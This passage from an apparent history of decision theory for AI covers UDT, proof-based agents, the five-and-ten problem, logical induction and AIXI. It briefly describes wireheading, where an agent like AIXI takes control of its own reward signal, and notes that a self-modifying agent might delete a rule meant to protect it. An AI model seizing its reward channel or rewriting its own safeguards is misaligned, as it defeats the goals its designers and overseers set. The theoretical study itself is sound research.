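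Suppose the agent knows that the coin landed heads and that the predictor will give her nothing. EDT, CDT and TDT all tell her to refuse to pay, because they take the result of the toss as given. Before the toss, however, being someone who pays was worth $4,950 on average, because payers lose $100 half the time and gain $10,000 the other half.

People who would refuse to pay can accept all of this and still say that the $10,000 belongs to a course of events that didn't happen, and that a sensible person uses what she knows. The case for paying is strongest if the agent expects many tosses, because agents who pay then actually end up richer. If there is only one toss and it has already landed heads, paying is certain to leave her poorer. Even people who agree about Newcomb's problem can disagree about whether to judge her by the odds before the toss or by what she knows when she acts.

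Dai later insisted that Nesov deserved the credit for both this problem and the idea of solving it by not updating. He claimed credit only for understanding Nesov's scattered comments and stating the solution more clearly.

### The world as a program that calls the agent

On 13 August 2009, Dai set out what became UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He explained that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon, so he had combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. Yudkowsky's summary of TDT followed six days later. Dai therefore had no published version of TDT to work from, though he knew something of it from discussion.

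Dai asks the reader to take the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. It must return a string Y. He then asks what follows if S, given X, returns Y rather than another string Z.

If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with input X will receive Y. If S has a description of how one of these programs works, it can trace what the program does next. The choice of Y also has consequences for programs that call a different subroutine, if that subroutine always gives the same output as S, returns only the first bit of S's output, or agrees with S on some inputs. This relation is called logical dependence, and it also holds between Yudkowsky's two calculators.

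Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program that runs S, or "a mathematical object which has S embedded within it" if physics turns out not to be computable. S may be unsure which program the universe is. He therefore gives it a list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on that it cares about, and a utility function U over the ways they might run. If E stands for one complete set of execution histories, with one history for each program, then S returns the Y that maximizes

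Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), summed over the possible E,

where P_Y(E) is the probability that the programs run as E describes if S returns Y on input X.

Two of Dai's examples show how this works. In the first, he writes counterfactual mugging as a short program that takes the result of the toss as its input. The AI starts with $100. After heads, the program calls S and takes away $100 if S pays. After tails, it calls the predictor's subroutine and adds $10,000 if that subroutine forecasts that S would pay on heads. S cares equally about the two runs of the program. If the predictor is always right, the balances are:

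| What S returns on "heads" | After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

S therefore pays. An agent that updated on seeing heads would ignore the "After tails" column and compare $0 with $100. Although its input is "heads", S keeps both runs at their original weight of one half, because the predictor's forecast in the other run depends on what S returns for that input. S can ignore only programs that never call it with X and do not otherwise depend on its output. Ignoring them does not change the comparison, so S never has to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

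Dai's second example is meant to show that an agent who never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, S states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which is higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. S considers every order in which the balls might come out. Its answer after seeing one red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red, and the best answer across those orders is 4/9. A Bayesian who updated would make the same predictions. The two methods lead to different choices when how well S does in a world where it observes one thing depends on how it would respond to observing another.

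### The missing mathematical intuition

S needs the probabilities P_Y(E), and Dai does not say how to get them. He assumes that S has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that forms beliefs about the likely results of each output. In counterfactual mugging, the subroutine would examine the predictor's code and estimate how much paying raises the chance that she forecasts payment. Paying costs $100 in one run and can gain $10,000 in the other, so S should pay if doing so raises the chance of a favourable forecast by more than one percentage point, which doesn't require a very accurate predictor.

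The subroutine plays the same role as the arrows in Yudkowsky's graphs and leaves the same problem unsolved. Like a TDT agent, S has to consider outputs that it cannot in fact return, and Dai doesn't explain how the subroutine should reason about them. He called handling logical uncertainty an open problem and described using expected utility for it as a placeholder. Other researchers later tried to replace the subroutine with formal proofs.

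Dai had been thinking about this for some months. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, posted to another mailing list in June 2009, he pointed out that an agent may be able to prove that one act has a higher expected utility than another without being able to compute either figure. An agent that can't prove which is higher needs a theory of mathematical uncertainty, "which I don't have", Dai wrote. He compared his view with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change would be an improvement. People act on mathematical guesses all the time, so Dai wanted a machine that would also accept changes that were only likely to help.

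UDT also does not specify what S should care about. People have preferences about physical things, and someone would have to translate these into preferences about how programs run, which Dai listed as a second major open problem. He also suggested that S should by default have preferences over every mathematical structure, because nobody can rule out that they all exist. This makes the translation harder and shows how strongly the everything-list still influenced the theory.

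### Yudkowsky's reaction

Yudkowsky commented on the post that there might be an argument that "forces" Dai's theory, much like the argument that had led him to TDT. Anyone who expects to face counterfactual muggings will want to be an agent who pays, he reasoned, and Dai had found a simple algorithm that does so. Unless somebody found a simpler one, "we may have to accept it". He congratulated Dai on possibly solving one of the open problems he had named. He had considered such reasoning for agents who care about copies of themselves, but had not thought to apply it to every update.

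He also called the theory "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards", because of what it implies about observers. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin. On tails, you will wake up in a red room. On heads, the experimenter will make an astronomical number of copies of you in green rooms and one copy in a red room. If you wake up, see red and regard yourself as a random member of whichever group exists, you should be practically certain of tails, because hardly anyone sees red after heads. A UDT agent instead bets as if the chance of tails were 50%. One copy sees red after either result, so the agent's choice on seeing red takes effect once in each of two equally weighted worlds.

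Yudkowsky thought this meant either accepting the self-indication assumption or giving up reasoning about observer selection altogether. In 1997, Dai had noticed that his own preferred answers reflected that assumption, while Yudkowsky gave the opposite answers.

The second is closer to how UDT works. In one version of the original experiment, everyone who wakes up can bet on heads. If each copy of the volunteer collects her own winnings and cares about the total, a correct bet pays twice after heads, and the volunteer should bet as if heads had a probability of 2/3. If the experimenter settles only one bet per run, the volunteer should bet as if the probability were 1/2. UDT determines the right bet in each case, but not which number is her real probability. Finney had suggested in 1997 that the two questions might have different answers. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for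 self-locating beliefs*, later built a theory around choices instead of probabilities, and found that the right choice depends on whether the copies are selfish or care about one another.

### Choosing a whole policy

The August version of UDT has a fault that Dai corrected in February 2010 in the post *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. Suppose the predictor copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees only its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. They win a prize if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

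Under the first version of UDT, copy 1 works out what would happen if S returned A on input "1" and what would happen if it returned B. Both outcomes depend on what S returns on input "2", which copy 2 is deciding by the same reasoning about copy 1. If copy 1 expects their outputs to match, both options look worthless. If she expects copy 2 to return A, she will return B, but copy 2 may likewise expect A from her and also return B. Nothing in the procedure makes them coordinate, although they run the same program and want the same thing.

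In the corrected version, UDT 1.1, S sets its actual input aside and first chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. For each policy f it computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over the possible E,

where M(f, E) is the probability, by the mathematical intuition, that the programs run as E describes if S follows f. S finds the best policy and then looks up what it assigns to the input it has received. For the two copies there are four policies, and two of them win: A for copy 1 with B for copy 2, or the reverse. Since both copies run the same code, they break the tie in the same way and settle on the same policy. Each then does her own part of it. In counterfactual mugging only one input matters, so the two versions agree.

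Dai had come close to this in the comments on his August post. He proposed that an AI should work out what its creator would have entered for the present input if the creator had had time to write a table of the best output for every possible input. But the creator would need some standard for filling in the table. Dai conjectured that an AI whose creator followed CDT would take one box in Newcomb's problem but defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Choosing a policy in advance is thus compatible with CDT, and UDT 1.1 still depends on the mathematical intuition to determine what else would change along with f.

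The idea of choosing a policy also had precedents in philosophy. A note quoted in *Timeline of decision theory* traces it to David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated choosing among overall plans, and to a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Comparing every possible policy takes a lot of computation, since two options and 20 possible observations already give more than a million policies.

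### Newcomb's problem and AIXI among Dai's motives

In June 2012 Dai posted a *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*. It includes Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma, and "wireheading/Cartesianism", the problem of how to design something like AIXI that would care about the outside world and not only about its sensory inputs. An agent wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what was supposed to earn the reward. AIXI is open to this because it receives its reward as part of its input. UDT's utility function instead applies to the whole history of a world-program, so S can value things that it will never observe.

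If the list is accurate, a known fault of AIXI was one of the reasons for UDT, so UDT did not come purely from the debate over Newcomb's problem. But Dai wrote the list almost three years after the theory, when he noticed that he kept writing comments of the form "UDT can be seen as a step towards solving X" and decided to collect them. People can easily mistake a problem that a theory turned out to help with for a reason it was devised. Dai was aware of part of this risk, since he says he left out problems that came up after his August 2009 post. The list also omits counterfactual mugging, the first example in that post.

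Older documents support several of the other entries. The 1997 experiment is about uncertainty over which observer one is, and the everything-list was about how to reason if all possible worlds exist. The entries also include logical uncertainty, illustrated by the Gödel machine, and uncertainty about whether the universe is computable. Dai had written about both in the mailing-list exchange of May and June 2009, just before he published UDT.

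That exchange comes closest to early support for the AIXI entry because it concerned Solomonoff's prior, which AIXI also uses. Dai objected that the prior leaves out universes that no computer could simulate. He also doubted that any prior could cover everything that has a short description. He argued that, for any well-defined distribution, a few words can describe the smallest number to which it assigns less than some tiny probability, and a number with such a short description should have a higher probability. Yudkowsky replied that the prior does not assume a computable universe and that no computable method of prediction can do much better in the long run, whatever the universe is like. Dai responded with betting games in which a person who can prove a few facts about an uncomputable sequence beats an agent that relies on the prior.

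Shortly before UDT appeared, Dai was looking for faults in the theory of prediction behind AIXI, and quoted one of Hutter's papers. But his complaint was about which universes the prior covers. He didn't say that the agent stands apart from the universe or that it values only its inputs, and neither the 2006 message nor the text of the August 2009 post mentions AIXI. The only evidence for that entry is his later statement, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

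The two lines of work were less separate for Dai than in Yudkowsky's argument for TDT. Dai had used Solomonoff's distribution to think about observers since 1999 and had been recommending a book on causal decision theory since 2002. He brought both to UDT, and in 2014 he argued that it answered the objection to AIXI. But his first motive came from neither line. When a commenter on the 2012 list complained about philosophers meddling in AI design, Dai replied that in 1997 he had had "no interest in AI at all". He had been wondering how people would cope with probabilities once someone could copy their minds.

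## Logical counterfactuals and agents that reason by proof, 2010–2016

Dai left the hardest part of UDT to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which was supposed to work out what would follow from each of the agent's possible outputs. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced this subroutine with a search for formal proofs. He claimed credit only for the formalization, which builds on ideas that Vladimir Nesov had developed from Dai's theory. Slepnev's version was precise enough for people to find out exactly how such an agent could go wrong. In the most serious failure they found, which doesn't involve a predictor, an agent that reasons by proof takes $5 when $10 is on offer because it has proved that if it takes the $10 it gets nothing.

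### Replacing intuition with proof

As in Dai's theory, the world is a program that calls the agent. Here the world program, U, returns a numerical utility, and the agent program, A, returns an action. A can read the source code of both programs, and neither is random, so A can be unsure only about the logical consequences of what it already knows. The aim is to write a single A that achieves high utility in many different worlds.

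Newcomb's problem looks like this, with 1 for taking the opaque box and 2 for taking both:

```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    if A() = 1: box2 = 1000000
    otherwise:  box2 = 0
    if A() = 1: return box2
    otherwise:  return box1 + box2
```

The first call to A is the prediction, and the second is the choice. A searches all proofs up to some maximum length for those that end in a statement of the form "if A() = a then U() = u". It then returns the action a with the largest u. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do.

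A can easily prove from U's code alone that if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000, and that if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000, so it takes one box.

In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since A in fact returns 1, the statement "if A() = 2 then U() = 5,000,000" is true, and A would take both boxes if it proved this and found no proof of a higher utility. Slepnev argues that A's own behaviour rules out such a proof as long as the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths. If A found one, it would return 2 and U would return 1,000, so the axioms would have proved something false. For the same reason, the largest u that A finds is the utility it actually gets.

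An agent with complete knowledge of its own code can still compare acts that it won't take. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) observed that the consequences of such acts look to the agent like consistent descriptions of possible worlds, although they are not. The term "logical counterfactual" later came to mean a statement about what would follow if a computation returned an output that it provably does not return.

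Proof search also helps with a question Yudkowsky had left open, how an agent could tell what else depends on its decision. Suppose that U makes the prediction by calling a different program that is a rewritten version of A. If A can prove that the two always return the same value, it will take one box as before, and nobody has to specify the connection between them. A commenter asked what the method added to replacing each call to A with a fixed action and comparing the results. Slepnev admitted that it added little when the calls are easy to see, but said that disguised copies were an exception. He also warned that the method works only for an agent's reasoning about itself. If A applied it to another agent B, it would "fail miserably", since B's behaviour doesn't depend on which proofs A finds.

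### The five-and-ten problem

Slepnev's agent is safe only if its limit on the length of proofs is high enough to include the easy ones. The required limit varies from world to world, and the agent cannot derive it from the code of U. An agent that searches without a limit needs some rule for when to stop, and it may stop at a proof that is valid but misleading. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) credits Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, with first pointing this out.

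In the standard illustration, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two programs like these:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    for a long time, search for proofs of
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
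    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

A takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better, which ought to be impossible. The reason it succeeds is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable in Peano arithmetic", and → for "if … then". The theorem is:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. Anyone who trusts the axioms believes this about every statement P, but by Löb's theorem, the axioms prove □P → P only when they also prove P.

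The usual proof uses a self-referential sentence L, equivalent to □L → P. If L has a proof, then so do □L → P and □L, the latter because arithmetic can verify any proof that exists. Together these give a proof of P. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves □L → □P. Combined with the starting assumption, □P → P, this yields □L → P, which is equivalent to L, so L has a proof. Arithmetic therefore proves □L, and P follows.

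Let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The agent proves P as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. A searches long enough to find a proof of it. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y, and A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A does not return 10, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" has a false premise. That makes the second half of P true as well.
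5. So if P is provable, it is true. The argument so far uses only the code of the two programs and elementary logic, so Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
7. A finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Because A's search is finite, a rigorous version of the argument has to account for the length of each proof. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that A always takes the $5 if it searches long enough.

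They call this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistake. A does take the $5, so in the logician's sense of "if", it is true that if A takes the $10, it gets nothing. A goes wrong by using this sense of "if" to work out what would happen. More time to think would not help, because the long search leads A to the wrong choice. Demski and Garrabrant compare A with a person who knows that she will take the $10 and wonders what would happen if she took the $5. She may imagine something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind, but this does no harm because she is taking the larger bill anyway. A's absurd prediction is about the larger bill, so A takes the smaller one.

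The example is slightly rigged, as they acknowledge, because A returns 5 when it finds a suitable proof and 10 when it doesn't, and this asymmetry decides which bill it takes. A more even-handed agent could look for any proof of what both actions lead to, trying short proofs first, and act on the first one it found. It would take the $10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But Slepnev (2012) showed that this depends on the genuine proof happening to be shorter than any spurious one. Suppose that U carries out a long calculation before it returns 10. A genuine proof that the $10 is better has to cover the whole calculation. A spurious proof in favour of the $5 doesn't need that part of the program, so it may be shorter. If the calculation instead ended with U returning 0, the agent might take the $5 because of the spurious proof and be right by accident.

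In Slepnev's main example, the agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and does whatever the proof shows to be best. The other program searches for a proof that taking the $5 is best and passes on what it finds. It succeeds by the same use of Löb's theorem, and the agent takes the $5. Slepnev concluded that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent choose any action. This is a problem for Dai's subroutine, because it means that true answers from an agent's mathematical intuition are not enough.

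*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) worked out exactly when the failure occurs for one simple class of agents. These agents can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that the action provably leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Its choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the payoff it asks about first for that action. Suppose that, for the $5 bill, it first asks about a payoff of $5. It then takes the $5 if it starts with $0 for the $10 bill, but takes the $10 if it starts with $10. The failure arises because the agent knows its own search order, which lets it work out which proof it would find first.

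### Doing whatever you prove you won't do

Nesov found a repair in April 2011, and Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published a version of it that December. The agent again has an oracle that knows which statements have proofs. It follows three steps:

1. If there is a proof that A() ≠ a, for any action a, do a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that "if A() = a then U() = u" has a proof. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
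3. Do the action with the highest payoff.

The agent never has to carry out the seemingly perverse first step, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe. If the axioms proved that the agent wouldn't do a, it would do a, and the proof's conclusion would be false. Sound axioms therefore allow no such proof. This rules out spurious proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove from the code of U that if A() = 10 then U() = 10. If it could also prove that if A() = 10 then U() = 0, it could combine the two into a proof that A() ≠ 10, because U cannot return both numbers. No such proof exists, so the agent finds only the true payoffs and takes the $10. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. The earlier derivation fails at its second step, because a proof of P would now make the agent take the $10, and P would then be false.

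With this rule, "the best action" has a clear meaning even in a deterministic world. If the axioms prove that some action is best, the agent takes it. For any action a that the agent doesn't take, the axioms cannot refute A() = a, so adding that statement to them doesn't lead to a contradiction.

An agent in Benson-Tilsen's model gets the same protection by first checking, for every action, whether it can prove that the action leads to the highest possible payoff. If it could prove that it won't do *a*, it could prove that *a* leads to the highest payoff, and so it would do *a* (or another action for which it had proved the same). Benson-Tilsen proved that no other search order guarantees the best result for an agent of this class that knows only which actions and payoffs are possible.

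*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses this order in a version of UDT that chooses between policies, and applies it to a blackmailer who has read the agent's original source code. He can release a computer virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent first looks for a policy that provably loses nothing. It finds no such proof for paying, since the blackmailer would then release the virus, but it finds one for refusing, since he then would not, and so it refuses. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, and the blackmailer, knowing this, would release it.

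The repair has several problems. As Benson-Tilsen notes, the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and an agent that could rewrite its own code might delete the rule. Nobody has shown that such an agent would keep the rule, so the theory may fail the test of reflective consistency that Yudkowsky had used against CDT. The oracle cannot be built, although one can defend it as part of a definition of good choice that no machine has to run. The agent also needs a proof of what each action leads to. Slepnev admitted that he had no good solution for games between players with different payoffs, where such proofs are often missing. Soares and Fallenstein point out the same difficulty for worlds that involve chance.

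The rule also protects an agent only when it reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always returns "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". Someone who uses proof-based UDT to find this program's best option can prove that it never returns "Medium". Because a false premise implies anything in logic, they can also prove that if the program returns "Medium", it earns 3. The method may therefore recommend "Medium", depending on which option it checks first. Soares and Fallenstein ask what it means to say that such a program could have chosen "High", and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

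By 2015 researchers were restating these agents in provability logic, which uses □ to mean "it is provable that". *From halting oracles to modal logic* is a tutorial on how to do this. The new notation made it easier to construct worlds in which such agents do badly. Suppose that action 1 earns the best payoff if the axioms don't rule it out and the worst payoff if they do, while action 2 earns something in between. A program that always takes action 1 gets the best payoff, but a proof-based agent takes action 2 because it cannot prove that action 1 would earn the best payoff. Löb's theorem would turn that proof into a proof that the agent won't take action 1. Defenders of proof-based agents can reply that this world is unfair, since the payoff depends on what the axioms prove about the agent as well as on what it does.

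### When greater reasoning power hurts

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is a better reasoner than the predictor. Slepnev posted an account of it in May 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor". The agent can simulate the predictor in full. The predictor cannot run the agent's program, and predicts its choice knowing only that the agent follows UDT and has a great deal of computing power.

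The agent runs the simulation and learns the prediction. After that, the prediction is the same whichever action the agent considers, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The predictor can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that predictably took one box, whether from weakness or principle, would get $1,000,000.

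In one formal version, each side is stronger in a different respect. The predictor uses the axioms of set theory, which are powerful enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, but it considers only proofs up to a certain length. The agent has only Peano arithmetic, but its search is unlimited. It looks first for an action that provably yields $1,001,000, then for one that yields $1,000,000, and so on down. Because the predictor's search is finite, the agent can trace it and prove how it ends:

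- If the predictor fills the box, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and takes both.
- If the predictor leaves it empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better, so it again takes both.

The predictor can prove all of this within its limit, so it leaves the box empty. If the agent and predictor swap axioms and search limits, the agent can prove that whatever the predictor proves is true. It therefore concludes that the prediction will match its choice, and takes one box for $1,000,000.

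One could argue that taking both boxes may be the right choice for the losing agent, because it has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent and so cannot rule out that the predictor is wrong. But the agent still proves that taking one box yields nothing and has no corresponding proof that doing so yields $1,000,000, which suggests that something is wrong with how it compares the two choices. The problem does not depend on the limit to the predictor's search. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* describes a version by Jessica Taylor that uses oracles, and the agent takes both boxes there too.

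A reader of Slepnev's post wondered whether the agent could prove that relying on long proofs would leave it with only $1,000. It could, but its decision rule gives it no way to respond by ignoring the long proofs it has found. The agent can also run out of time. In a 2012 variant, the predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. If N is a large number with no short description, any proof about this world is long because it has to include N, and an agent that tries every possible proof in order needs more than N steps to reach it.

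Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler game, also from Slepnev, in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Both have reasoned well, but the agent gets $8 less than the person even though it is the better predictor.

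UDT was supposed to prevent this kind of loss by not updating on observations. In these cases, though, the agent calculates what the other party will do instead of observing it, and then takes the result as given, as an ordinary agent does with an observation. To take one box, it would have to choose a policy as if it hadn't done the calculation. But it needs to do some reasoning to understand the problem, and neither Dai's theory nor the proof-based versions specify how much of that reasoning it should set aside.

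### Probabilities for logical facts

People make most decisions without proving anything, and they are unsure about many matters of logic, so an agent might do better with probabilities. Löb's theorem was a reason to try this in related work too. The theorem is an obstacle for agents that must prove their actions will meet some standard in order to keep their properties over time. Stuart Armstrong noted that agents that reason probabilistically do not face this obstacle, according to Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025).

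The obvious method is to calculate the expected utility of each action conditional on A() = a. This brings back EDT's inability to evaluate acts with zero probability, because an agent that knows its own code and all the logical consequences of its beliefs is certain of what it will do. A version of Nesov's rule would have the agent immediately take any action with zero probability. Benson-Tilsen points out that, in the leading framework of the time, this might ensure only that each action's probability is infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction.

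If the agent is uncertain about logic, its conditional probabilities may be well defined but can still be useless. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post described a world that returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent in the example is 99% sure that if it takes action 1 it will get 1, and 99% sure that if it takes action 2 it will get 5, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Both beliefs are then true, the first because the agent doesn't take action 1, which makes its premise false. The commenter had once hoped to identify good probability assignments by penalizing those that give high probability to false statements, but this agent's assignment would avoid the penalty.

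In September 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a general theory of logical uncertainty called logical induction. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it proves more theorems. These probabilities work like prices in a betting market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. To qualify as a logical inductor, the algorithm must set prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists, and that its probabilities converge and are consistent with one another in the limit. A logical inductor also learns patterns well before it can prove the individual cases. For example, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of pi, it will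 learn to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

This supplied much of the theory of mathematical uncertainty that Dai had said in 2009 he didn't have. But an agent can estimate well whether it will take the $10 and still estimate badly what would happen if it did. Suppose an agent with a logical inductor faces the five-and-ten problem every day and starts out expecting the $10 bill to be worth nothing. It takes the $5 each time, and the probability it assigns to taking the $10 falls towards zero. A trader who knows better could buy shares in "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10", but these pay out only if the agent takes the $10. It never does, so the market gives the agent no reason to correct its conditional estimate. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a general pattern, in which a bad estimate keeps the agent from taking the action that would show the estimate to be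 wrong.

The problem remains even though no real machine can be certain what its hardware will do. An agent that expects to take $100 only when a cosmic ray has struck it has well-defined conditional probabilities, but they mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that is only 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can often still go through the spurious proof within that 95%. A designer can also force the agent to try every action occasionally, which gives it real evidence but causes other difficulties.

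The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether an agent needs to suppose anything impossible. Writing about functional decision theory, he suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option in the problem she faces. Agents of that kind are possible, so the supposition involves no contradiction. This would help someone who is unsure what kind of agent she is. It is less clear how it helps a program that knows its own code, unless the program sets that knowledge aside and has some way to work out what else would be different if it were another program. Benson-Tilsen considered a similar shortcut, in which A tests how U would respond to other programs in A's place. It gives the right payoffs in the simple worlds of that model. Benson-Tilsen still preferred to study agents that deduce the consequences of their own output, because such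 agents could recognize copies of themselves.

### A problem without a predictor

The five-and-ten problem has no predictor, the part of Newcomb's problem that skeptics can blame. It also has no copy of the agent, and the agent knows everything relevant about the world. Philosophers who disagree about Newcomb's problem would all tell the agent to take the $10. An intervention seems to give this answer too, since setting A's output to 10 makes U return 10, but it requires deciding which part of the world to set. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this choice is far from obvious when the agent consists of transistors or neurons and no single item in a detailed model of the world is "the action".

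Demski and Garrabrant used the example of choosing between two bills to show how little anyone understood about what an action's consequences are, even when the agent only has to pick the larger sum. They did not expect future machines to hesitate over that choice. The difficulty can arise without a predictor, for any agent that can reason about its own code.

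## AIXI and the objection that it stands outside its world, 2000–2014

Slepnev's proof-searching agents can pick the smaller bill because they read their own code and reason about what they will do. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter began to develop in 2000, does neither. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, but none of these hypotheses covers how AIXI itself chooses. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) starts from the premise that decision theory already solves rational choice for an agent who knows the true probabilities of her environment. AIXI is his answer to what an agent should do when she doesn't know them.

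### The formula

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles, numbered from 1 to m. In cycle k it outputs an action aₖ. The environment then sends back an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a number rₖ, the reward. In chess, the reward might be +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives AIXI's rule for choosing aₖ in one line. With its last sum written separately as W, the rule is:

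aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ over oₖrₖ of … max over aₘ of Σ over oₘrₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W

W = Σ 2^(−length of q), summed over the programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Here U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and not a utility function.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. It takes AIXI's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. W is the total weight of the programs that would print exactly this sequence of observations and rewards in response to these actions. The sequence includes everything AIXI has already seen, so AIXI learns by dropping any program that got part of it wrong.

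The alternating maximums and sums describe planning backward from the last cycle. In that cycle, AIXI would take the action with the highest average reward, given everything it had observed by then. From this it calculates the best action for the cycle before, averaging over what it might observe in between, and it repeats the step back to the present. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent's best reply instead of averaging over possible replies.

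For decision theory, the most important feature of U(q, a₁…aₘ) is that the actions a₁…aₘ are inputs to the environment program q. The program specifies what happens after any sequence of actions, but not where the actions come from. AIXI compares two actions by giving each to the same programs with the same weights, which has the effect of an intervention. A CDT agent intervenes by starting with a graph in which her act has causes and deleting the arrow from them, whereas AIXI has no such arrow to delete. Critics call such an agent Cartesian or dualistic, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because the formula treats it as separate from its environment and connected to it only by fixed input and output channels.

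AIXI couldn't include itself in its hypotheses even if the formula had a place for it, because its hypotheses are all programs and no program can compute what AIXI does. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. But AIXItl is itself too large to fit within those limits.

Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, partly by proving that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that this is a weak distinction, because every policy has the same property in the class of all computable environments. AIXI's intelligence score can also be arbitrarily close to the minimum if the weights used to measure intelligence come from a different universal computer from the one AIXI uses.

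### What AIXI does in Newcomb's problem

AIXI evaluates its actions by something like an intervention, but that isn't enough to show that it is simply a CDT agent and takes both boxes. Hutter's 2012 overview doesn't discuss Newcomb's problem, and the answers below come from applying the formula directly, not from a published analysis. They assume the rewards are in dollars.

Suppose first that AIXI plays once and can't see into the opaque box. Three kinds of program matter:

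| What the program does | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fills the box before reading the action | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Leaves the box empty before reading the action | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reads the action, then pays to match it | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The formula only requires a program to print the right observations and rewards. Read literally, a program of the third kind describes a box that fills itself after the choice, but because the reward arrives after AIXI acts, the program predicts the same results as a true account of a perfect predictor. It is also short and computable, even though perfect prediction of AIXI is not computable.

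Let w be the share of the weight that goes to programs of the third kind. Taking one box instead of both gains $999,000 if one of these programs is right and loses $1,000 otherwise, so AIXI takes one box if w is more than 0.001. If AIXI has long experience of ordinary boxes, whose contents don't depend on what anyone does later, w may be below 0.001. Watching other people play could raise it, because "the box is full whenever the player takes only that box" is a short rule that also covers AIXI's own turn. Whether AIXI takes one box in the one-shot problem therefore depends on its experience and on which universal computer is used.

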